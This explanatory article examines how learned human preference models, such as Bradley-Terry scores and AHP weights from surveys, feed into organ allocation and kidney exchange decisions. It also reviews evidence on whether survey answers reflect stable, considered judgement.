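# Learned human preferences in public policy, medicine and safety-critical decisions

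## What a learned preference is and how it enters a decision

A preference model is a statistical or AI model that uses people's past choices to predict what they would choose in new cases. Economists have long used such models to forecast demand. Stanford's lecture notes *Human Preference Models* describe an early example, in which Daniel McFadden predicted demand for the Bay Area's BART rail system before it existed. More recent proposals would use a model's predictions to help decide what a hospital, a government or a machine should do, often on behalf of people who cannot speak for themselves or whom nobody has time to ask.

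One donor kidney could go to either of two patients. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has waited 3 years, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited 8. A committee could choose between them, or someone could ask members of the public about many such pairs, fit a model to their answers and give its prediction some weight in the decision. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried a version of this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They first asked 100 people which facts about a patient a kidney policy ought to consider, and kept the three most popular kinds: age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. They then asked 289 other people on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine having a single kidney to allocate. Each person chose between two patients at a time, in all 28 possible pairings of eight fictional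 patients. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94% of the comparisons, while the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

Those percentages describe how 289 people answered. How they bear on who should get a kidney depends on what kind of answer the respondents were giving, so we need to distinguish several terms that are often used as synonyms.

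### Preference, interest, value and considered judgement

*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks X above Y. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2024) also describes the ranking as "total", meaning that it takes in everything the person regards as relevant. An interest is what is good for a person, whether or not anybody wants it. For example, patient B has an interest in the kidney even if all 289 respondents pick A. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses "value" for ideas about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. One such idea is that a fair system does not pass over those who have waited longest.

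A considered judgement is a view that a person holds after learning the facts, weighing reasons and having the chance to revise it. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists his conditions. The person should be reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and not in a position to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also sets aside hesitant judgements.

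The kidney survey meets some of these conditions, because its respondents had nothing at stake. But they took 7 minutes on average, which leaves at most 15 seconds a choice. Freedman and colleagues also say that people who make such judgements for real should have expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. It seems fair to call the answers preferences, but not considered judgements.

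A preference also leaves out the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that it is only an ordering of two options, which people construct from their reasons and values. Suppose two respondents would both give a kidney to a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, one because the younger patient will get more years out of it, the other because the older patient has already had a long life. If the 30-year-old had a poor prognosis, the two may well disagree, and nobody could have predicted that from their first answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which lists kidney exchange among its examples of preference-based design, makes the same criticism, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects to treating all feedback alike when some of it reflects deep moral commitment and some a surface-level liking. The missing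 reasons may do little harm in cases very close to the ones in the survey, but the further a new case is from them, the more the prediction depends on reasons that nobody recorded.

### Stated, revealed and learned preferences

Stated preferences are what people report when asked, while revealed preferences are what an observer infers from their behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, and Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable".

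Inferring preferences from behaviour also has practical difficulties. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, calls the gap between what people do and what they want the "inversion problem". The gap arises from habit, fatigue, context and strategy. Doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire, so a model that learned from every prescription would record tiredness as a preference. Gabriel adds that behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, which excludes most emergencies. These problems make hypothetical questions appealing, but their weakness is that the answers have no consequences for anyone.

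A learned preference is a model's prediction for a new case. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) treats explicit data, such as ratings, and implicit data, such as purchases, as equally suitable for learning preferences. A learned preference differs from the preferences in the data because nobody has expressed it. For example, the kidney survey offered only two ages, 30 and 70, but a model that treated age as a number could also score a 50-year-old, whom no respondent had judged.

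Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, tested how well learned preferences predict a person's choices. They asked each of 26 people roughly 40 questions, fitted a separate model to each person's answers, and then asked the same people ten new questions each. The models predicted 75.8% of the new answers correctly. Most of the errors were close. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a model counts as wrong only when it scores the rejected option higher by more than 0.1, on a scale where the criterion weights sum to 1.

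### From answers to a score

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a score and the chance of choosing one over another depends on the difference between their scores. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Freedman and colleagues write the same model as a ratio, a/(a + b), where a and b are the exponentials of the scores used here. In the linear version, an option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. For example, the fitted weights might be 0.08 for each life-year gained and 0.10 for each year waited.

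| | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Contribution to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0.08 | 20 | 10 | +0.8 |
| Years waited | 0.10 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Score | | 1.9 | 1.6 | +0.3 |

With d = 0.3 the formula gives 0.574, so the model predicts that people choose A about 57% of the time.

The weights are estimated from respondents' answers. Each time a respondent picks patient A over patient B, the computer records the differences between the two (here, A gains 10 more life-years and has waited 5 fewer years) and which one was chosen. It then finds the weights that make all the recorded answers most probable. These weights give an exchange rate between waiting time and life-years. In this example, one year of waiting offsets 1.25 life-years, so the patients' scores would tie if B had waited 11 years instead of 8.

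The 57% is a prediction that if many people like those in the survey were shown this pair, about 57 in 100 would pick A. It is not the probability that A ought to have the kidney, or a measure of how much stronger A's claim is. In the kidney survey, the top profile scored 1.00 in the ratio form and the runner-up 0.236. These scores imply that about 81% of people would choose the first, but Freedman and colleagues warn that they do not mean saving the first patient is more than four times as important.

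The 57% figure also doesn't show what produced it. Perhaps 57 people in 100 firmly favour A and 43 firmly favour B because of something the survey never recorded, such as a relative on dialysis. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this "hidden context", information that affects people's answers but never reaches the model. Or perhaps everyone finds the pair close and wavers. A single pooled formula returns 57% for both the real dispute and the near indifference. The scale of the weights is similarly ambiguous. Doubling both weights leaves the exchange rate at 1.25 but raises the forecast to 65%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the general form of this model, in which a "rationality parameter" runs from random choice to perfectly consistent choice. In a fitted model, that parameter is confounded with how much people care. Replacing the formula with a language model can lose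 even the 57%. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that on kidney choices where people vary, language models more often gave one fixed answer.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński's distinction between prediction and prescription points to a more basic limit. Tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecast can turn out right or wrong, but a decision about treatment may have no such ground truth. The 75.8% in the heart study therefore measures agreement with the respondents, and more testing of that kind would not show that an allocation was correct.

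### Four stages, and a value choice in each

Stanford's *Whose?*, another chapter of the same textbook, divides the process into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision. It argues that each stage involves an implicit choice about whose preferences matter, and the organ studies support this.

Elicitation means asking people questions designed to reveal their preferences, usually pairwise comparisons, in which respondents choose between two options. Researchers must decide whom to ask and what to ask about. The 26 people in the heart study came from academic communities, and the researchers dropped those who quit partway. Eighteen people in the first kidney survey named dependants as a proper consideration, but dependants fell below the cutoff for the second survey, which therefore could not show how much anyone cared about them. Zilberstein and colleagues object to comparing patients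 because they think such questions confuse means with ends. They asked instead about results for the whole system, such as survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. This is a reasonable way to learn what people want a system to achieve, but it works less well for someone who cares how the system treats each patient, regardless of the overall results.

The learning stage fixes which preferences the model can represent. A linear score assumes that enough of one good always makes up for a lack of another, so it cannot represent someone who thinks no gain in life-years could justify skipping the longest-waiting patient. Zilberstein and colleagues accept this limit because they proved that without some such structure, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. They also gave language models the written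 explanations of 13 participants, and none of the models predicted better than the linear score (79.2% at best, against 82.3%). With so few participants, this is weak evidence for linearity in general, but it is a reason to doubt that a richer model would obviously do better.

Aggregation turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. The heart researchers averaged their participants' weights, which they describe as one option among many. Voting theorists have studied many other methods, which can pick different winners from the same ballots. The average weight on surviving a year on the waiting list was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so many participants' own weights were some distance from the average that was used. Pooling all the answers into a single Bradley-Terry model is also aggregation, and it gives more influence to people who answer more questions.

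At the decision stage, someone chooses when to follow the result and when to override it. Stanford uses the example of software that helps academics review papers. The software could help a habitually harsh reviewer to be consistently harsh, which respects his preference, or nudge him towards the norms of his field, which protects the authors. His past reviews cannot determine which of these the software should do.

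### What the model gets to decide

The same prediction can be used to inform a person who makes the decision (advisory use) or to determine the outcome directly (deciding use). Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) describe an advisory system in *Beyond Predictions*. It learns a model of the preferences of each stakeholder, meaning anyone affected by a decision or responsible for carrying it out. It then combines these models with forecasts of each action's effects and recommends an action. They intend the system to supplement existing prediction systems rather than replace them.

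A model can also set a default, which takes effect unless somebody objects. This is formally still advisory use, but in a busy ward where objecting takes time and a written reason, the default could come close to being the decision. The distinction between advising and deciding matters because it affects who is accountable for the outcome.

Learned preferences that are used to break ties decide outcomes, but only within a narrow range. Freedman and colleagues applied their weights only when several ways of matching donors to patients would produce the same, maximum number of transplants. Respondents had never compared two patients of one kind with three of another, so their answers did not justify giving up transplants to favour one type of patient. A tie-breaker can still matter a great deal when ties are common. In simulation, the algorithm matched patients with the best-scoring profile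 nearly twice as often as those with the worst. At the other extreme, a model decides alone, as it would in a self-driving car with a fraction of a second to choose whom to hit.

Learned preferences appeal for different reasons in medicine, public policy and safety-critical decisions. In medicine, the current alternative is often poor. Freedman and colleagues report that committees set the weights in kidney exchanges ad hoc and often opaquely, whereas a fitted formula at least gives the same case the same score at any time of day. For a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, a prediction from the choices of similar people might partly reflect what the patient would have wanted. In public policy the appeal is mostly lower cost, since a model that has learned from one round of questions can estimate support for many proposals that pollsters have never asked about. In safety-critical decisions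 the appeal is speed, because the time to decide may run out before anyone could consult a person.

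## Community preferences as weights in organ allocation

The best-documented attempt in medicine to put people's ratings into a working allocation rule comes from the United States, where the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for distributing organs from deceased donors. Its older rules sort patients into categories, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital. Under these rules, a lung could go to a patient just inside the circle ahead of a sicker patient just outside it.

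The network's alternative, "continuous distribution", replaces the categories with a composite score. A rating scale converts each fact about a patient, such as the distance to the donor hospital, into a number between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The network's committees built the rating scales largely from clinical evidence. But clinical data cannot determine how much a child's priority should count against a sicker adult's claim, so the network asked patients, transplant staff and the public to help set the weights.

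### How ratings become weights

The network used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which turns ratings of pairs of criteria into a numerical weight for each criterion. Participants say which of two criteria should count for more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). AHP treats each rating as a ratio. In the kidney survey in the previous section, participants only chose between patients and did not rate the strength of their preference.

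Suppose someone rates urgency 3 times as important as survival after the transplant and 5 times as important as proximity, and rates survival twice as important as proximity. Each rating goes in one cell of a grid, and its reciprocal goes in the mirror-image cell.

| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
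| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Proximity | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three entries, so for urgency it is the cube root of 15, or 2.47. The three means add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

These ratings are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is worth 3 times survival and survival is worth 2 times proximity, urgency should be worth 6 times proximity, but the person said 5. To measure the inconsistency, AHP multiplies the grid by the column of weights, divides each result by the corresponding weight, and averages the three answers. Perfectly consistent ratings of three criteria give exactly 3, and these give 3.004. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of criteria) gives an index of about 0.002. Dividing this index by 0.58, the average for random grids of this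 size, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003. Thomas Saaty, who devised AHP, suggested that ratios up to 0.10 are acceptable.

If the same person had instead rated proximity 5 times as important as urgency, the ratings would be circular and the consistency ratio would be 1.23, which is less consistent than random answers. The check matters because the arithmetic would still produce weights (0.27, 0.28 and 0.44). But it only detects contradictions, so someone who clicked "equal" for every pair without reading them would get a perfect result.

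Reading these answers as ratios is also questionable. When a participant picks "strong" on the scale, the calculation treats one attribute as five times as important as the other, but few people who choose the word probably mean anything so exact.

### The 2020 lung exercise

The first prioritization exercise covered lungs, and Alcorn (2020) reported the results in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*. Of the 196 participants, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a group that included recipients and their relatives. Participants spent eight minutes on average, or about half a minute per comparison.

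The network also hired the research firm RTI International to work out what weights its existing policy implied. RTI analysed records of past matches and found the points system that came closest to reproducing them. This is a revealed preference analysis of a policy instead of a person. The table compares the results with the ratings of the network's Lung Committee, the community ratings with each group counted equally, and the weights the network later used, as reported in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). All figures are percentages.

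| | Old policy, inferred | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Age (under 18) | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Biological difficulty of matching | 5 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Prior living donor | none | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Proximity and efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

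The committee's column adds up to only 91%. The 10% for biology is probably a misprint for 19%, the figure needed to match the balance of 54% equity and 46% utility that Alcorn gives elsewhere.

Much of the 81% weight for proximity comes from how the analysts measured distance. In an additive score, a weight is the number of points between the best and worst values on a scale. The analysts compared a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which Alcorn concedes might be infeasible in practice. With less extreme distances, proximity still outweighed every other factor, but by far less. Participants seem to have wanted distance to matter less than it did, but the difference between 81% and 10% does not measure how much less.

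The groups disagreed about what should matter most. On average, priority for children ranked first and efficiency last. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Staff of organ recovery organisations ranked priority for prior living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. The old lung score had given urgency twice the weight of survival, but members of the general public, asked about the same two components, gave urgency 36% and survival 64%.

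The adopted score gives urgency and survival more weight than the community did, and gives prior donors less than half the weight the community gave them. It also measures survival differently. Participants rated the importance of surviving for at least one year after a transplant, and some commented that a year was too short. The adopted score uses expected survival over five years. Even if the committee had copied the community's 19% weight for survival, it would have applied that weight to a measure participants had not rated.

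### What happened to the lung score

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. According to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, more patients received transplants and fewer died while waiting for one. Disparities persisted for patients with blood type O and for those whose antibodies rule out many donors.

These results are encouraging for continuous distribution as a whole, but we can learn little from them about the weights. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist and Posttransplant Outcomes* (Kwon, Caboti-Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared adults listed in the year before the change with those listed in the 18 months or so after it. The study covered 6,398 transplants. The new weights and rating scales took effect on the same day the old boundaries were removed, so a before-and-after comparison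 cannot separate their effects or show whether the community's ratings improved anything.

The network first corrected the score in September 2023, when it changed the points for blood type to help patients with type O. It made a larger correction after a dispute about compliance. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found a rise in "allocation out of sequence", in which organs go to patients outside the order that the score sets. The rise coincided with the new lung score, which ranked patients from a wider area and so involved longer journeys and more hospitals. The network's board hoped that simpler logistics would improve compliance.

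On 20 November 2025 the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and shrink the other weights in proportion (OPTN, 2025). Out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen close to its earlier level (OPTN, 2025). In the Lung Committee's modelling, deaths on the waiting list rose once the weight on efficiency went above 15%. A 15% weight with a new distance scale avoided most of the modelled harm to children and patients with blood type O, though short patients remained vulnerable.

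The new distance scale matters more than the new weight. Under the 2023 formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points. The weight rose by half, but the penalty for those 600 miles rose about sevenfold. Type O blood, which gets the most points of any blood type, is now worth 4.7 points. The urgency scale matters just as much. Under the 2023 score, a patient likely to live for half of the next year without a transplant got about 4 of the 25 urgency points, and one likely to live for 30 days got about 19. People who debate only the weights would miss most of these effects, and the 2020 ratings don't show what shape the scales should have.

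The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board makes it permanent. In a letter that 17 other patient groups supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that the board had acted "despite unanimous opposition from the Lung Committee". That is broadly right, since the whole committee was uncomfortable with changing the score at that point. But it also voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that the 15% option was the most responsible one if the board insisted on acting.

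The public could comment only after the change took effect. In the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, directors of lung programmes in California and Washington asked the network to suspend the change. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution, had at first stressed its harm to fairness but came to see some merit in it. He argued that a greater weight on efficiency could reduce the incentive to keep patients waiting until they are extremely ill. His argument is about how hospitals respond to a score, which a survey of attributes cannot measure.

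### The 2022 kidney exercise

The network had meanwhile repeated the exercise for kidneys. Larkin (2022) reported the results in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*. The kidney exercise drew 431 participants, but fewer of them were patients. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65%, patients 10%, and the general public and others 1%. The rest worked elsewhere in transplantation, medicine or research.

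Participants compared eight attributes, which the network presented as short patient profiles. For example, the profile for urgency described a patient with no remaining way to have dialysis, and the one for efficiency described "a very nearby candidate". After four days, the network reworded the efficiency profile to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away. These profiles were extreme cases, so weights drawn from them may not suit patients who fall between the extremes.

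Overall, participants preferred the urgent patient to every other profile. Patients who are extremely hard to match biologically came second. Responses split between children and prior living donors, and both came ahead of patients with excellent expected survival. Patients who had waited 10 to 15 years came next, followed by people who needed a kidney after a liver transplant. The nearby patient came last.

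Larkin gives one set of weights from the raw answers, which come disproportionately from hospital professionals, and another that counts six groups equally. In the second set, around four people from the general public and other backgrounds have the same total influence as some 280 hospital professionals, so each of the four counts about 65 times as much as a professional. Four people cannot represent the public, though counting groups equally may be a reasonable way to stop one profession from dominating. Larkin tells the committee that "this is not a public opinion survey" and that it should read the participants' comments alongside the ratings. Her report gives no consistency ratios, so readers cannot tell how many participants contradicted themselves.

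In their comments, participants who favoured prior living donors gave different reasons that the ratings did not capture. Some thought that donors had earned priority, while others wanted to encourage more people to donate. One donor had been promised a place at the top of the list and thought that anything lower would be "acting in bad faith". These reasons could all produce the same rating, but they have different implications for policy. If the aim is to encourage donation, the right weight depends on whether priority increases it. A promise to past donors applies whether or not priority increases donation, but it gives no reason to offer the same priority to future donors.

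Other comments challenged the idea of a separate weight for each attribute. Several participants wanted distance to count for more when a kidney was of lower quality, because these kidneys tolerate long journeys less well. One objected to comparing children with patients who have excellent expected survival, since children would normally be expected to survive longer anyway. A committee could use different weights for different kinds of kidney, but it would have to get the idea from the comments, because nothing in the ratings suggests it.

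The Kidney Committee was free to depart from the results. It had to consider them together with its own ratings and the requirements of federal law, and then choose sets of weights. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, would then simulate those sets.

Policymakers need simulation because they cannot tell from the weights alone who would get a transplant. If waiting time makes up 15% of the score, for example, they still don't know how many more long-waiting patients would get a kidney. A simulator applies a proposed set of weights to a stream of patients and donors, and estimates who would receive transplants and who would die waiting. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, say that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since simulation arrived in 1995, and they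 describe newer ones for the kidney policy. Optimisation tools generally work in the opposite direction. Policymakers specify the results they want, such as fewer deaths or shorter journeys, and the computer searches for weights that would achieve them. Policymakers therefore make value judgements about outcomes instead of attributes, much as the heart transplant researchers in the previous section recommended. Community ratings of attributes then become at most a starting point for the search.

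In late 2026, nearly five years after the exercise, the older rules still govern who gets a kidney from a deceased donor. The network paused the kidney project in July 2025, after HRSA halted all new work on continuous distribution so that the network could first deal with out-of-sequence allocation (*Modernization in Action*). The Kidney Committee's chair told members that the project was "shelved for now" and acknowledged their frustration, according to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2025). The committee turned to a faster process for placing kidneys that hospitals are reluctant to accept. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the most recent official account, the pause will last until the network has fixed out-of-sequence allocation.

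### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Researchers took a different approach in kidney exchange, which involves living donors. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible. If two such patients are each compatible with the other's donor, they can swap donors, and longer cycles are also possible. A computer searches for the best combination of swaps because there are too many combinations for people to check.

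Freedman and colleagues ran this search twice so that they could break ties using the scores they had learned from lay people's choices. The first search finds the largest possible number of transplants, and the second picks, among the combinations that reach that number, the one whose recipients have the highest total score. Suppose two patients with blood type B both have donors of type A, and the only pair either could swap with has a type A patient and a type B donor. Only one of the two can swap, and the second search picks the one with the higher score.

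The researchers ran 20 simulations of a kidney exchange over five years, with pairs arriving and leaving every day and half of all matches falling through. The exchange matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores for age and drinking, so the scores changed who received kidneys but not how many people did. Nearly all of the change fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Pairs that are easy to match usually found a swap whatever their profile, so a low score did them little harm.

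Freedman and colleagues also replaced the learned scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches barely changed. This is reassuring because the size of the learned scores came from a formula with no obvious moral meaning. But it also means that the matches depend mainly on the order of the scores, which varied with the model. When each profile had its own score, light drinkers with skin cancer in remission ranked above heavy drinkers without cancer, in line with the respondents' choices. When the researchers built the scores from separate weights for age, drinking and cancer, the order of these two profiles reversed. They do not explain the reversal, which is odd enough that it may be an error in the table. If it is real, which patients get priority would depend on a technical choice between two standard versions of the same model.

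An algorithm with a single set of scores also never acts on a minority's view. Freedman (2020) tried to fix this in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* by estimating a distribution of weights, instead of one set, from the same 289 people's answers. The distribution's average reflects what people tend to prefer, and its spread reflects how much they differ. Each time a new pair enters the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's donor kidney. The weights do not represent that donor's own views, and the scores still only break ties.

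Freedman compared this method with the single set of scores and with no scores, in 50 simulated runs of five years each. She measured how high each recipient's profile ranked under the weights drawn for that donation, from 1 (most preferred) to 8. The median of the average ranks was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with the single set and 4.06 with no scores. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. With the single set, patients with the top profile almost always got a match, while sampling gave results between that and equal treatment of all profiles.

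The sampling method's better average rank is weaker evidence than it looks. Freedman judged all three methods by the randomly drawn weights, but only the sampling method used those weights to choose matches, which gave it an advantage. The test shows that the method does what she designed it to do, but since nobody asked the respondents about its results, it is unknown whether they would prefer them.

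Sampling also gives up the consistency that made a fitted formula attractive. Two patients with identical profiles and equally good matches could fare differently because the computer drew different weights for their potential donors. People who think a fair lottery is the right response to deep disagreement may accept that. But some patients would be passed over because of an opinion about age or drinking that the computer had picked at random.

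## Whether survey answers record considered judgement

The people whose answers supplied the weights in the kidney exchange simulations answered each question once and spent a few seconds on it. Anyone who lets such answers settle later cases is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. People have settled views about cases like these.
2. Their survey answers reveal those views.
3. The preference model can express those views.
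4. A correct prediction of a judgement carries the same authority as the judgement.

If all four are true, a model's prediction can stand in for the person's judgement. But a model can predict survey answers well even if some of them are false, so high accuracy does not show that its predictions can replace that judgement.

### Asking the same question again

If people have settled views and their answers reveal them, they should answer the same question the same way each time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 questions per session. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but their results cover only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled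 the order of the patients and their details to make the repetition less noticeable. They intended three of these pairs to be easy and three to be hard.

In one hard pair, 53% of the answers were for patient A, who would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, had one elderly dependent and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years of life and be able to work longer hours, had waited 3 years, had no dependents and was obese.

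Response stability is the percentage of times a person gives their more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks A 8 times out of 10 scores 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was about 99% on the easy pairs in both studies, and between 86% and 88% on the three hard pairs in the larger study. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability on controversial pairs as 10 to 18%, although their averages for individual pairs imply 10 to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

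These scores can make answers look more stable than they are. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. Two answers from the same person also differ from each other more often than either differs from that person's usual choice. On the least stable pair, the published average and spread imply that two random answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time.

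Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the pair described above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. When a message asked them to confirm their choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The amount of information doesn't explain much either, since people were 99% stable on one pair that differed in all five respects. How closely a person rated the two patients was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that people wavered more on hard pairs when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (a rank correlation of 0.54).

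It seems that most people have settled views on easy cases but many do not on close ones. This makes the answers less useful, because few committees need help with easy cases. Close cases also matter most for fitting the model, since they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other. Excluding hesitant judgements, as Rawls does, would therefore remove many of the most informative answers.

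A defender could reply that wavering does little harm by the person's own standards, since someone who thinks two patients have almost equal claims will find either choice nearly as good as the other. The person may even have a settled view that the case is a tie, which the survey gave them no way to express. Boerstler and colleagues accept that indifference could explain some of the instability, but point out that the patients themselves care which of them is chosen. I think this is a good reason to let people call a case a tie, and then to settle ties by a method we can defend to the patient who loses.

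### A change of mind or noise

Asking a question several times and using the most common answer can reduce the effect of wavering, but it helps most with people who were already fairly steady. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each lapse is independent of the others. The majority of three answers would match their usual one about 95% of the time. For someone whose answers split 55 to 45, asking three times raises the figure only from 55% to 57%.

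Averaging also assumes that a person's answers scatter around a single view. If someone changed their mind halfway through the two weeks, the average of their answers may describe a view they never held.

Researchers look for such changes by measuring model stability, which is how much models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions agree. Boerstler and colleagues compared these models' predictions across every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time. The researchers also generated answers from a fixed rule, and the models fitted to those answers agreed only 88% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers.

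Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves only 6 points more than they agree with strangers, but the true gap is probably wider. They fitted each session's model to about 60 answers, whereas the models they used to compare different people drew on all of a person's sessions, or up to 600 answers. Models fitted to fewer answers will agree less even if the person never changes.

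Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight facts about each patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three valid sessions. On average, between 6% and 20% of their answers to a repeated question went against their usual choice, with more changes on pairs that involved several trade-offs. The researchers' measure of model stability corrects for agreement by chance:

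model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The researchers then divided people at the median on each kind of stability. Of these people, 147 were steadier on both measures, 153 were less steady on both, and about 100 were steadier on only one. A median split puts about half of any sample in the less steady half, so these numbers do not measure how common instability is. The groups did differ in how well models could predict them. One type of neural network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people less steady on both measures than for those steadier on both. When the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones,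 errors for the less steady people clearly grew with time in three of the four tests.

The steadier people also changed over the sessions, coming to rely more on the facts they already considered most important. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and need to ask people for their reasons.

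Highly stable answers do not show that a judgement is considered. Someone who always picks the younger patient will give perfectly stable answers, whether they have thought hard about age or never read the other details.

Repeated sessions can show which answers to distrust, but one study gives little sign that information about stability makes a model much more accurate. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a measure of stability to three types of model of a whole group's kidney choices and tested each type on two datasets. Accuracy rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in the other two, and it never changed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

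### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

A person may have a settled view and report it faithfully, yet the model may be unable to represent it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used thresholds or other rules that do not fit a simple weighted sum. One participant cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Others thought dependent children mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

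A linear model gives too little weight to crossing a threshold and too much to increases beyond it. Suppose someone gives a patient 1 point for having any dependants, however many. The true values for zero, one and two dependants are then 0, 1 and 1. The straight line that best fits these values rises by half a point per dependant. The first dependant therefore gets half the weight the person intended, and the second adds half a point when the person intended none. For a patient with six dependants, the line would add 3 points instead of 1.

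The interviews also revealed problems that no formula could fix. Four people changed their opinions while explaining them. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but then used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six people lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and some said that more information might change their answers. When the researchers described several strategies, many participants said that weighting the facts was closest to their own, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not exactly how much more. Participants were still forming some of their views during the interviews, so a model fitted to their first answers would have been based partly on unsettled opinions.

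Richer models can deal with the thresholds. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, kept the Bradley-Terry formula but replaced each fixed weight with a curve. The difference in scores becomes:

d = [h₁(A₁) − h₁(B₁)] + [h₂(A₂) − h₂(B₂)] + …

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for the first fact, such as the number of dependants, and h₁ is a curve that converts those values into points. Every curve is a straight line in a linear model, but in the richer model a curve can jump at a threshold or flatten out, and its shape can depend on one other fact about the patient.

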